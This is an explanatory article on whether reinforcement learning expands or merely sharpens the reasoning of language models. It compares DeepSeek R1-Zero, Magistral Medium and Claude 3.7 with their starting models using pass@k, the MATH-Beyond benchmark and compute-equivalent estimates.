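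Besides the rise on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH benchmark went from about 55% to 90%. (The January 2025 version of its paper gave 71.0% as the final AIME figure, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats.)

These are averages over single attempts, so they give little information about how many problems V3-Base can solve. If it solved every AIME problem in 15.6% of attempts, its pass@64 would be above 99.9%. If it always solved the same four or five problems and never solved the others, its pass@64 would be no higher than its pass@1. Reinforcement learning would have done very different things in the two cases, but the accuracy curve would start at about the same point.

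DeepSeek's results table for V3-Base and its descendants has no AIME, MATH-500 or programming scores for the base model. Like the Qwen Team, DeepSeek normally drew 64 answers per AIME problem, but it reports pass@64 only for R1, which solved 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%) at least once.

Majority voting does give a lower limit on how many problems R1-Zero can solve. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer to each problem, 26 of the 30 answers (86.7%) were correct. (*Brief analysis* treats voting as a change to the reinforcement learning, but voting only combines a finished model's answers.) The most common answer can be right only if at least one attempt was right, so R1-Zero must have solved at least 26 problems within the 64 or fewer answers per problem that DeepSeek used for voting.

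A tester could therefore learn something by sampling only V3-Base. If it solved fewer than 26 problems in 1,024 attempts each, R1-Zero would have greater coverage with far fewer attempts, which would be strong evidence of expansion. If V3-Base solved 26 or more, the tester would have to sample R1-Zero too. This outcome is quite possible, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 23. AIME 2024 may be too easy to reveal an expansion in models this strong, but harder problems would need longer answers, which cost more.

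The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati expects sharpening. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he explains that if the correct answer is already among the base model's 15 most probable ones, training can make it the most probable. This fits how GRPO works, but nobody has reported whether V3-Base's correct answers to hard problems were that probable.

### Longer answers

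R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, which DeepSeek describes as the model learning to spend more time thinking. At step 8,200 the company raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from answers that the old limit would have cut off. A test with a limit of 32,000 tokens might also cut off some of the fully trained model's solutions.

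The answers may have grown longer because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, penalizes wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the version DeepSeek first published divides each answer's update by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without this division (and without another by the standard deviation of the rewards), its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up.

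This bias can't easily explain why R1-Zero's correct answers grew longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, yet Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH questions were eight times as long as V3-Base's. Its wrong answers had grown by about the same factor. Answers are marked right or wrong only after they are written, so a tendency to write at length could spread from wrong answers to right ones, but longer reasoning may also have helped the model answer correctly.

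DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. If answers grew about eightfold, as they did on MATH, these words may not have become a larger share of the text. The change is clearer for "wait", which was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000.

### The closest outside comparison

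Liu and colleagues, who also made the Oat-Zero-7B model that Yue and colleagues tested, ran both V3-Base and R1-Zero on their own hardware. They sampled eight answers to each of 500 MATH questions, which appears to be the closest anyone has come to publishing the missing test. Most of V3-Base's wrong answers became right after reinforcement learning, although R1-Zero more often failed to follow the required format.

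They report pass@8 for V3-Base but not for R1-Zero, and eight attempts are too few to show where the curves might cross. For a separate analysis, they drew 100 answers from R1-Zero to every question on which it had shown self-reflection. They did this within about two months of the model's release, so sampling it on a fairly large scale was already feasible. If they had also drawn 100 answers per question from V3-Base, they could have compared the two models' pass@100 on those questions.

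But MATH would have been a poor choice for that comparison. R1-Zero solves 95.9% of the benchmark's usual 500 test problems with one attempt at each, which leaves almost no room for either model to outscore the other. Liu and colleagues also took their questions from the benchmark's public training set, so V3-Base may have been trained on some of the solutions.

AIME 2025 would carry less risk of contamination, because V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark question or solution, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases.

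A tester would also have to choose the base model's prompt carefully. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and 38.2% with the question alone. Reinforcement learning that started from the unsuitable prompt would appear to add ability that the prompt had only suppressed. V3-Base, by contrast, answered more questions with DeepSeek's prompt than without it. Its starting score of 15.6% is therefore probably less misleading, but it may not be the best V3-Base can do.

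### Why R1 is the wrong model to compare

R1 is better known and easier to rent than R1-Zero, but it is a poor substitute because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on worked solutions, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-235B. The AIME 2024 scores of R1's intermediate versions show how much this fine-tuning matters.

| Model | Training after V3-Base | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | None (R1-Zero at the start of its training) | 15.6% |
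| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of long solutions | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | New fine-tuning of V3-Base on a larger dataset | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

R1's last run of reinforcement learning started from Dev3 and added only 1.7 points. R1 scored 64.2 points higher than V3-Base, but 62.5 of those points were already there after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning contributed to those 62.5 points indirectly, through the fine-tuning data. To make the examples for Dev1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them to sound more conversational, and used a language model to rewrite the rest.

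DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, is the wrong baseline for a similar reason. It shares V3-Base's pretraining but has had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Measuring from it would cut R1-Zero's apparent gain from 62.3 points to 38.7.

ARC Prize considers R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because its training did without human-written reasoning.

### Reasoning text in the pretraining data

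V3-Base was trained on a great deal of written reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which affects how to interpret a comparison with R1-Zero. If V3-Base had already learned from web pages to check its work, reinforcement learning could have made that behavior more common without creating it.

DeepSeek presented self-reflection as something that emerged during R1-Zero's training. In its best-known example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". Liu and colleagues found similar passages in the base model, V3-Base. In one solution about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

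Liu and colleagues counted such cases by combining a keyword search with the judgement of a small OpenAI model, since each method alone produced false alarms. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so reinforcement learning did increase the behaviour. But when they split R1-Zero's 100 answers to each question into those with reflection and those without, the reflective answers were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions. Finding reflection in V3-Base is therefore weak evidence about which hard problems it can solve. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when its answer is already going wrong.

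DeepSeek has been fairly open about where the habit could have come from. It says that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces this statement. DeepSeek adds that the large amount of mathematics and code in the training data exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

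Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* covered the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* and reported DeepSeek's position that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Some of those outputs could still have entered the training data from the web, and outsiders can't check how many because they don't have that data.

V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, before OpenAI announced o1 that September, and o1's full chain of thought has never been public. So any OpenAI text in the data probably came from ordinary chat models, whose solutions are short and seldom backtrack. V3-Base also looks less like a trained assistant than the Qwen models do. When Liu and colleagues gave six base models questions without a special prompt, V3-Base was the least likely to answer rather than continue the text, while the Qwen2.5 models always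 answered.

As a further check, DeepSeek applied pure reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So reinforcement learning can produce large gains without text from an earlier reasoning model. But these are again single-attempt scores, and DeepSeek compared the trained model with a different fine-tuned model rather than with the starting checkpoint. The base model had presumably also been trained on many human-written solutions.

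To measure the effect of the reasoning text itself, someone would have to pretrain V3-Base again without it. That would cost far more than sampling, and ARC Prize notes that DeepSeek has not published a reproducible way to create its weights from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they added text instead of removing it, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text before reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

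| Pretraining of the Llama model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Plus mathematical web text and questions with worked answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 3.5 points to the original model and more than 20 to the one that had also been trained on worked answers. Before reinforcement learning, that second model had the lowest single-attempt accuracy of the three, so this score did not predict how much it would gain. V3-Base could likewise have much more ability than its 15.6% indicates.

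## Magistral Medium: a before-and-after pair that could be rented

Yue and colleagues could not run their test on o1, Qwen3-235B or R1-Zero, so they rented two models from the French company Mistral AI. Magistral Medium is a reasoning model, and Mistral Medium 3 is the model it was trained from. Mistral says the two differ only in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists that model's weights as closed, and Mistral offered Magistral Medium to developers as a preview through its API (a paid interface). Pass@k is calculated only from a model's answers, so an outsider can measure it without the weights.

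On two mathematics contests, Magistral Medium did much better than its starting model with one attempt per problem, but its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. That fits the sharpening account. However, the contests are nearly too easy for a model this strong, so they could show little about whether it gained abilities that the starting model lacks.

### How Mistral trained it

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, describes applying GRPO to Medium 3 without first fine-tuning it on reasoning examples. Mistral removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It also loosened the cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that rare but useful reasoning steps could become more common. An answer in the wrong format scored 0, and a well-formatted one scored 0.1, plus another 0.9 if it was correct. Small adjustments to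 the reward discouraged answers close to the length limit and encouraged reasoning in the user's language.

The choice of training problems matters more to the dispute. Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematics problems and kept the 501,000 that were complete and had answers a program could check. An older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each one 16 times, and Mistral discarded the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral used the rest to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then had this stronger model attempt each problem in the original set 16 times. Mistral again removed the easiest and the unsolved problems, leaving 38,000. It also used 35,000 programming problems.

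Magistral Medium was therefore trained mostly on mathematics problems that a smaller model could already solve at least once in 16 attempts. Choosing such problems is efficient, but it makes sharpening the likely outcome. A run on harder problems might have had a different result.

As the model improved, Mistral moved to harder problems and raised the answer length allowed without penalty from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens in two steps. Each AIME score below is either an average over 64 attempts or the result of a majority vote among them.

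| Benchmark | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 21.2% | 64.9% |
| AIME 2025, majority vote of 64 | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 29.1% | 59.4% |

As with R1-Zero, the majority votes give a lower bound on coverage. Within 64 attempts, Magistral Medium solved at least 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 25 of the 30 from 2025, while Medium 3 solved at least 13 and 9. Medium 3's true coverage may be much higher, because a model can reach the right answer several times and still give a wrong answer more often.

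### The test

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Yue and colleagues report giving both models AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with a limit of 40,000 tokens, as Mistral had done. With one attempt per problem, Magistral Medium solved about 7 more problems than Medium 3 on the 2024 contest and about 8 more on the 2025 one. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts (k) rose, and they report little or no benefit from reinforcement learning at high k. They conclude that their small-model result holds for reasoning models near the frontier, but leave open whether it would hold if reinforcement learning were done on the scale of pretraining. In their December conference slides, they repeat the result and label it "preliminary".

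The paper plots the curves, but its text does not give the largest k or the gap remaining at that k. In the paper's other experiments, the largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024. The text reports that the gap narrowed, a milder result than for the small Qwen models, where the base model eventually overtook the trained one.

Mistral's own scores imply a gain about twice as large at k = 1, equal to 14 problems on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025. Both teams used the same token limit, so that can't explain the difference, but the prompts might. Mistral's standard prompt tells the model to draft its thoughts at any length, and Medium 3 might score higher with that instruction. The preview model on the API may also have differed from the one in the paper.

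The explanation affects how to read the curves. If Medium 3 scored higher in Yue and colleagues' test than in Mistral's, part of the gain Mistral reported came from how it had measured the starting model. If Magistral Medium scored lower, their test understated what reinforcement learning had achieved, perhaps at every k.

Mistral trained Magistral Medium to write at length, so each of its attempts probably used many more tokens, and therefore more computation, than one of Medium 3's. A comparison at equal token budgets, rather than equal numbers of attempts, would have favoured Medium 3 more.

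### Why the gap narrowed

The gap was almost certain to narrow somewhat, because pass@k can only rise as k grows and can't exceed 100%. Once the stronger model's curve flattens, the gap can only shrink. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium had at most three problems left to solve after Mistral's 64 attempts.

How fast the weaker model catches up depends on how often it succeeds. This table gives the chance of solving a problem at least once.

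| Success rate per attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.4% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on one problem from 1% to 80%. The trained model leads the base model by 79 points at k = 1, by about 53 at k = 64, and by almost nothing at k = 1,024. So the lead can shrink as k grows even when the improvement is very large. To judge whether training added anything, a reader needs to know the gap at the largest k.

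The curves could have stayed apart despite the ceiling. If Medium 3 had been unable to solve ten of the AIME 2024 problems, its curve would have levelled off at 20, and Magistral Medium would have kept a lead of at least seven. Any convergence means Medium 3 reached right answers to most of the problems that Magistral Medium solved. Reinforcement learning probably wasn't necessary for those problems, provided that the answers came from sound reasoning.

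The AIME is easy enough for these models that it could hide two other effects. Magistral Medium may have lost the ability to solve some problems, but if it still solved 27 of the 30, Medium 3 could overtake it by at most three. It may also have learned to solve problems harder than any on the AIME, which this test would not show. The small Qwen models solved fewer problems, which left enough room for losses to show.

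The measurement is also coarse because there are only sixty problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on its contest, so one or two rare successes can close much of a small gap.

### Equal scores and equal reasoning

Even if the curves did meet, the two models might not reason equally well, because some of the right answers may be guesses. A model that picked at random from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would be right 0.1% of the time and, according to the table, would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Real models guess less evenly, and on many problems their wrong answers cluster around a few values. But at large k, luck helps the weaker model more, because the stronger one has already solved nearly every problem.

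Yue and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that pass@1024 can be noisy on AIME. Their programming tests and hand checks address this for smaller models, but for the Mistral pair they report only the two AIME contests. A programming test would have been useful, since Mistral reports that Magistral Medium doubled its starting score on LiveCodeBench.

Two models with equal totals may also have solved different problems. If each solves 28 of 30, each could solve up to two that the other can't. Even if they solve the same problems, one may use better methods. Wen and colleagues found signs of this in a trained Qwen model, but nobody has published a similar check on the Mistral pair.

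A test may also use too few attempts to find a solution that the base model can produce. On their project page, Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, because training draws millions of samples. They think it is very unlikely to find one that appears once in 10 billion. But a test with 1,024 attempts would miss a one-in-100,000 solution 99% of the time. If training then made that solution common, it would look like a new ability, although by their account the base model already had it.

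Yue and colleagues encountered a mild case of this with *AceReason-Nemotron*. NVIDIA had reported that, within 64 attempts, its trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, did not. When they kept sampling the starting model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. They published a correct chain of thought for each.

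In one of Mistral's experiments, reinforcement learning on programming problems alone raised a 24-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 32.2% to 49.7%. Training on mathematics alone raised it to 62.5%. Programming training therefore produced more than half the single-attempt gain that mathematics training did. General habits, such as working for longer and checking results, are a more likely source of that part of the gain than new mathematical methods. Mistral also found that the 24-billion-parameter model's average reward grew roughly with the logarithm of answer length. Whether learning to think for longer counts as new reasoning depends on the definition, but a starting model that sometimes thinks for long enough by chance would catch up at large k.

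### What Medium 3 had already learned

Mistral asks in its paper how far pure reinforcement learning can take "a large base model", but names Mistral Medium 3 Instruct as the starting checkpoint. That model was already trained to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense. The comparison is still valid because it needs only the checkpoint from just before the run, but it can show only what this run added to a finished chat model. If the earlier fine-tuning had reduced the variety of Medium 3's answers, a true base model might have had greater coverage, and the comparison wouldn't show that loss.

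Nobody outside the company knows what Medium 3's training contained. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no disclosure of the model's training stages, its data, its size or any model it was derived from. Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, more than three months after DeepSeek published R1, so the training text could have included solutions written by reasoning models. Mistral's statement that it used no reasoning examples before reinforcement learning applies to the step from Medium 3 to Magistral Medium, and doesn't explain how Medium 3 came to solve a quarter of AIME problems.

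Both contests also took place before the release, and Stanford CRFM found no disclosure of overlap between training and test data. So memorized answers could have inflated Medium 3's coverage, as they could have for Qwen2.5.

The claim that only reinforcement learning separates the two models depends on Mistral's own account. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a former employee alleged that the company had secretly distilled its latest model from DeepSeek and presented it as a success of reinforcement learning. The database entry's AI-written summary doesn't name the model, and it records an allegation rather than a finding. Mistral's paper describes an experiment in which the company fine-tuned Medium 3 on about 1.3 million answers from public datasets, including many generated by R1, and then applied reinforcement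 learning. Mistral states in the paper that it did not make Magistral Medium this way.

Hidden distillation could bias the test in either direction. If Magistral Medium had learned from another reasoning model's solutions, its coverage should have grown, as it did for distilled Qwen models. A small remaining gap would then be stronger evidence against expansion by reinforcement learning. If Medium 3 had learned from such solutions, it would already have had abilities that reinforcement learning might otherwise have had to add.

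### How far one pair can stand for others

Yue and colleagues present the comparison as an experiment on scaling up model size, but Mistral has not published the size of either model. Medium 3 is presumably larger than Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small 3, but it may or may not be much larger than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that Yue and colleagues had already tested. The comparison therefore extends their evidence to a more capable model that is probably, but not certainly, larger.

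"Near the frontier" was a fair description if R1 is the standard. Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 against R1's 79.8%, and the two were within a point of each other on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But OpenAI had already released o3. When Medium 3 came out, Epoch AI ranked it 25th of 115 models. It now ranks 157th of 248 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 133 against a best of 173. The result is weak evidence about today's strongest models, whose developers may use far more reinforcement learning and different training problems.

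A single training run is also a small sample. The effects of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely across the five small models that Cai and colleagues trained. A second run from Medium 3, with different problems or more exploration, might have produced different curves.

Mistral did release the weights of a smaller relative, Magistral Small, but it fine-tuned that model on Magistral Medium's solutions before the reinforcement learning. The paper reports that reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 65.4% to 70.7%, while its majority-vote score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. The drop is two problems, which could easily be noise, and majority voting doesn't measure coverage. Pass@64 for the same two checkpoints would have been more informative.

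### MATH-Beyond: problems chosen because the starting model fails

A benchmark can avoid the ceiling by including only problems that the starting model can't solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built one for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They argue that many base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts, so those benchmarks can't show whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems.

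The researchers began with 53,682 problems from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, two public collections of reinforcement learning problems. They kept those with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice questions and those that depended on a picture. A distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 16 attempts at each remaining problem, and the researchers kept problems it failed. They then took a random sample of these and kept only those where o4-mini or GPT-5 mini reproduced the official answer within two attempts. This guards against problems that look impossible because the answer key is wrong.

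That left 184 problems. The team drew 1,024 answers to each from 21 models, close to 4 million answers in all. At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 models the team classed as base models failed on 41. Those 11 include two distilled models, because developers often start reinforcement learning from distilled models. The problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5's median difficulty rating for them was 4 out of 10.

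Grading needed as much care as selection, because a grading error can make a starting model appear to fail a problem it has solved. The team found seven ways in which standard checking programs reject correct answers, for example by reading only the first marked answer when the model later corrects itself.

For each trained model, the researchers took the problems that its starting model had failed 1,024 times and calculated the share that the trained model solved within 1,024 attempts. They call this share the expansion rate.

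| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Unsolved at the start | Newly solved | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Nemotron, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Nemotron, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
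| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning added only a few solved problems, far fewer than distillation did. NVIDIA's *ProRL* argued for longer training, but the second version of its Nemotron model solved only two more problems than the first. DeepScaleR solved only six, even though it had probably trained on some of these very problems, since it shares its name and developers with one of the two source collections. GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce on a problem where every attempt failed. Skywork-OR1 did best of the four. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its training allowed more exploration because it used a higher temperature and kept the model's output varied.

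They caution that the distilled models had a different training setup, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is only illustrative. The distilled models' teachers had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far in treating every newly solved problem as an expansion "by definition". They chose problems that the starting model had failed to solve in one round of 1,024 attempts, but the same model might solve some of them in another round. Suppose its true success rate on each of the 115 problems was 0.01%. An unchanged copy would then have a 9.7% chance of solving each one in a second round and would solve about 11 in total, as many as the better Nemotron model did.

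It is possible to work out how much of the gain luck could explain. Let q be the chance that a model fails a given problem 1,024 times in a row. An unchanged model fails in the first round and succeeds in the second with probability q(1 − q). Of the problems it failed in the first round, the share it should solve in the second is about

1 − Σq² / Σq

where the sums run over all the candidate problems. Whatever the mix of difficulties, this share can't exceed the average of 1 − q, which is the share of problems the model should solve in a single round. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved 69 of the 184 candidates, or 37.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter one solved 46%. All four reinforcement learning results are below these limits, so luck alone could in principle account for them. The two Qwen3 base models solved 39% and 37%, and their distilled versions went well beyond that.

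These limits are generous, and some of the gains from reinforcement learning are probably real. A control that gave the starting model another 1,024 attempts at the same problems, counted in the same way, would settle the question. The researchers advise anyone using the benchmark to measure the starting model first, although they expect its score to be close to zero.

The benchmark removes the ceiling, but because the starting model scores zero, it can't detect problems that training made unsolvable. Nemotron's 11 gains could come with many losses elsewhere, and finding them would require a separate test on problems of ordinary difficulty. Because the answers are whole numbers, a model could also guess some of them correctly.

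MATH-Beyond doesn't answer the question for Magistral Medium, because Medium 3 might solve many of its problems. Models of up to 8 billion parameters fail them, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect some larger open models to fail some of them too, but they lacked the computing power to check. A tester with access to both Mistral models could apply the same method to harder problems, keeping those that Medium 3 fails in all of 1,024 attempts and then giving both models 1,024 new attempts at each. If Magistral Medium then solved far more of them than Medium 3, with sound reasoning, neither the ceiling nor lucky resampling could explain the difference.

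## Comparing likely relatives: GPT-4o with o1, Claude 3.6 with 3.7

Yue and colleagues could pay to use both models in the Mistral pair because Mistral had named the starting model. OpenAI never named the starting model for o1. Anthropic says its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet when extended thinking is off, but that description does not specify what the upgrade included.

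When the base model is not available, analysts compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from. The two best-known estimates use average accuracy, so they measure how much the model improved but can't show whether it solves problems that its predecessor never could. A third, much rougher estimate allows eight attempts per task.

### The compute-equivalent gain

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 10 means that reasoning training raised the score as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have. The calculation has five steps:

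1. Collect benchmark scores for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and estimates of the compute used to pretrain each one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Choose a reasoning model and its supposed starting model, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
4. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide that by the compute used to train the starting model.

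A common curve of this shape is s = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C)), where s is the score, C is the compute, and a and b come from the fit. Suppose b is 1.5, the starting model lies on the curve at 50%, and the reasoning model scores 75%. The gain is then 10^(ln 3/1.5), or about 5.4. If b were 1, the same two scores would give about 12.5, so the result depends heavily on the slope of a curve fitted to a handful of models. The result is also very sensitive to small score differences near the top of a benchmark. With b at 1.5, going from 50% to 52% multiplies the gain by 1.13, but going from 95% to 97% multiplies it by 2.3.

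Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation with several OpenAI reasoning models on the hardest MATH problems and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME, and then did the same for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

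The improvement was also uneven. Reasoning models did hardly any better on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement. Ho and Berg suggest that developers can train more easily on tasks with checkable answers, and that GeoBench may depend more on how well a model interprets images. The second explanation is incomplete, because reasoning models did improve on another benchmark that uses images.

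The estimate has errors in both directions. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably rises faster than it would from compute alone. The compute matched to o1's score is then too low, which makes the estimated gain too low. But o1 writes much more than GPT-4o before answering, and the benefit of that extra writing is included in the gain, which makes the estimate too high. Ho and Berg describe o1's reasoning training as both fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, so even a perfect estimate would combine the effects of the two.

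They could not extend the method to Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because there were too few data points to fit a curve. DeepSeek also partly distilled its chat model V3 from an early version of its reasoning model R1 that was built on an older base model. Comparing V3 with R1 would therefore leave out the improvement V3 had already gained from that early version.

### Ord's split

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. Claude 3.7 suits this because users can switch its extended thinking on or off without changing the weights. They used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6, as the starting model. They attributed the difference between 3.6 and 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the total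 gain. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

However, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.6 even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied the length by another 10 to 20. To correct for this, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used Epoch AI's data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) to plot 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly on a straight line.

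Let L(t) be the score on that line at length t. If 3.6 scores s₀ with answers of length t₀, and 3.7's longest answers have length t₁, the total gain splits into two parts:

- gain at equal length: L(t₀) − s₀
- gain from longer answers: L(t₁) − L(t₀)

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
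| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Claude 3.6 falls only slightly below 3.7's line, so Ord credits most of the gain to moving along that line by giving longer answers. On the MATH problems, these answers are up to 30 times as long. Users pay for the extra length on every question, unlike training, which the developer pays for once.

Correcting for length makes a considerable difference. On MATH, 28 points for a thirtyfold increase in length is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much is worth 6 to 9 points. By this estimate, 3.7 without extended thinking should score 12 to 15 points above 3.6, with about half of that gain coming from length, whereas Ho and Berg's method attributes all of it to training.

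Ord's line also has weak points. Even 3.7's shortest answers were longer than 3.6's, so he had to extend the line beyond the measured points to compare the models at equal length. On OTIS Mock AIME, 3.6 scored near the bottom of the scale, where a straight line can't continue for long. Ord says that with S-shaped curves, the gain from training is still much smaller than the gain from length.

### Whether using a long answer well is the new ability

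A model also has to be able to use the extra length. If Claude 3.6 had written 30 times as much, it might have repeated itself or abandoned correct answers. In that case, without the training, it could not have gained the 28 points that Ord attributes to length. The MATH figures start from 3.6's ordinary score and don't include its score at the greater length, which would settle this.

| Model | At 3.6's usual length | At about 30 times that length |
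|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 | 0 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 | +6 | +34 |

If the unknown entry is 0, longer answers add nothing without the training, and one could credit the training with all 34 points. If it is 28, the training adds 6 points at either length. Ord's split adds training first and length second, and the opposite order could give a very different split. The same problem arose when dividing Qwen3-235B's improvement between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

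Ord doesn't deny that training made the long answers useful. He writes in a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that reinforcement learning "unlocked" them. His concern is who pays and how often, and his split works for that purpose even if the unknown entry is 0. It is less useful for deciding whether the model gained an ability.

Yang's tests of open models show that the unknown entry need not be 0. On some problems, starting checkpoints did much better when they were allowed up to 64,000 tokens. But a shorter limit had been cutting off their answers, and an ordinary chat model may stop early whatever the limit is.

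Whether the result counts as expansion also depends on whether the models are given equal numbers of attempts or equal numbers of tokens. With equal attempts, a problem that only 3.7's long answers can solve is a new success. But 3.6 would get about 30 attempts for each of 3.7's longest ones if tokens were equal, so a fair test of Ord's pair could compare 3.6's pass@30 with 3.7's pass@1. The data he used contain only average scores, which don't allow that comparison.

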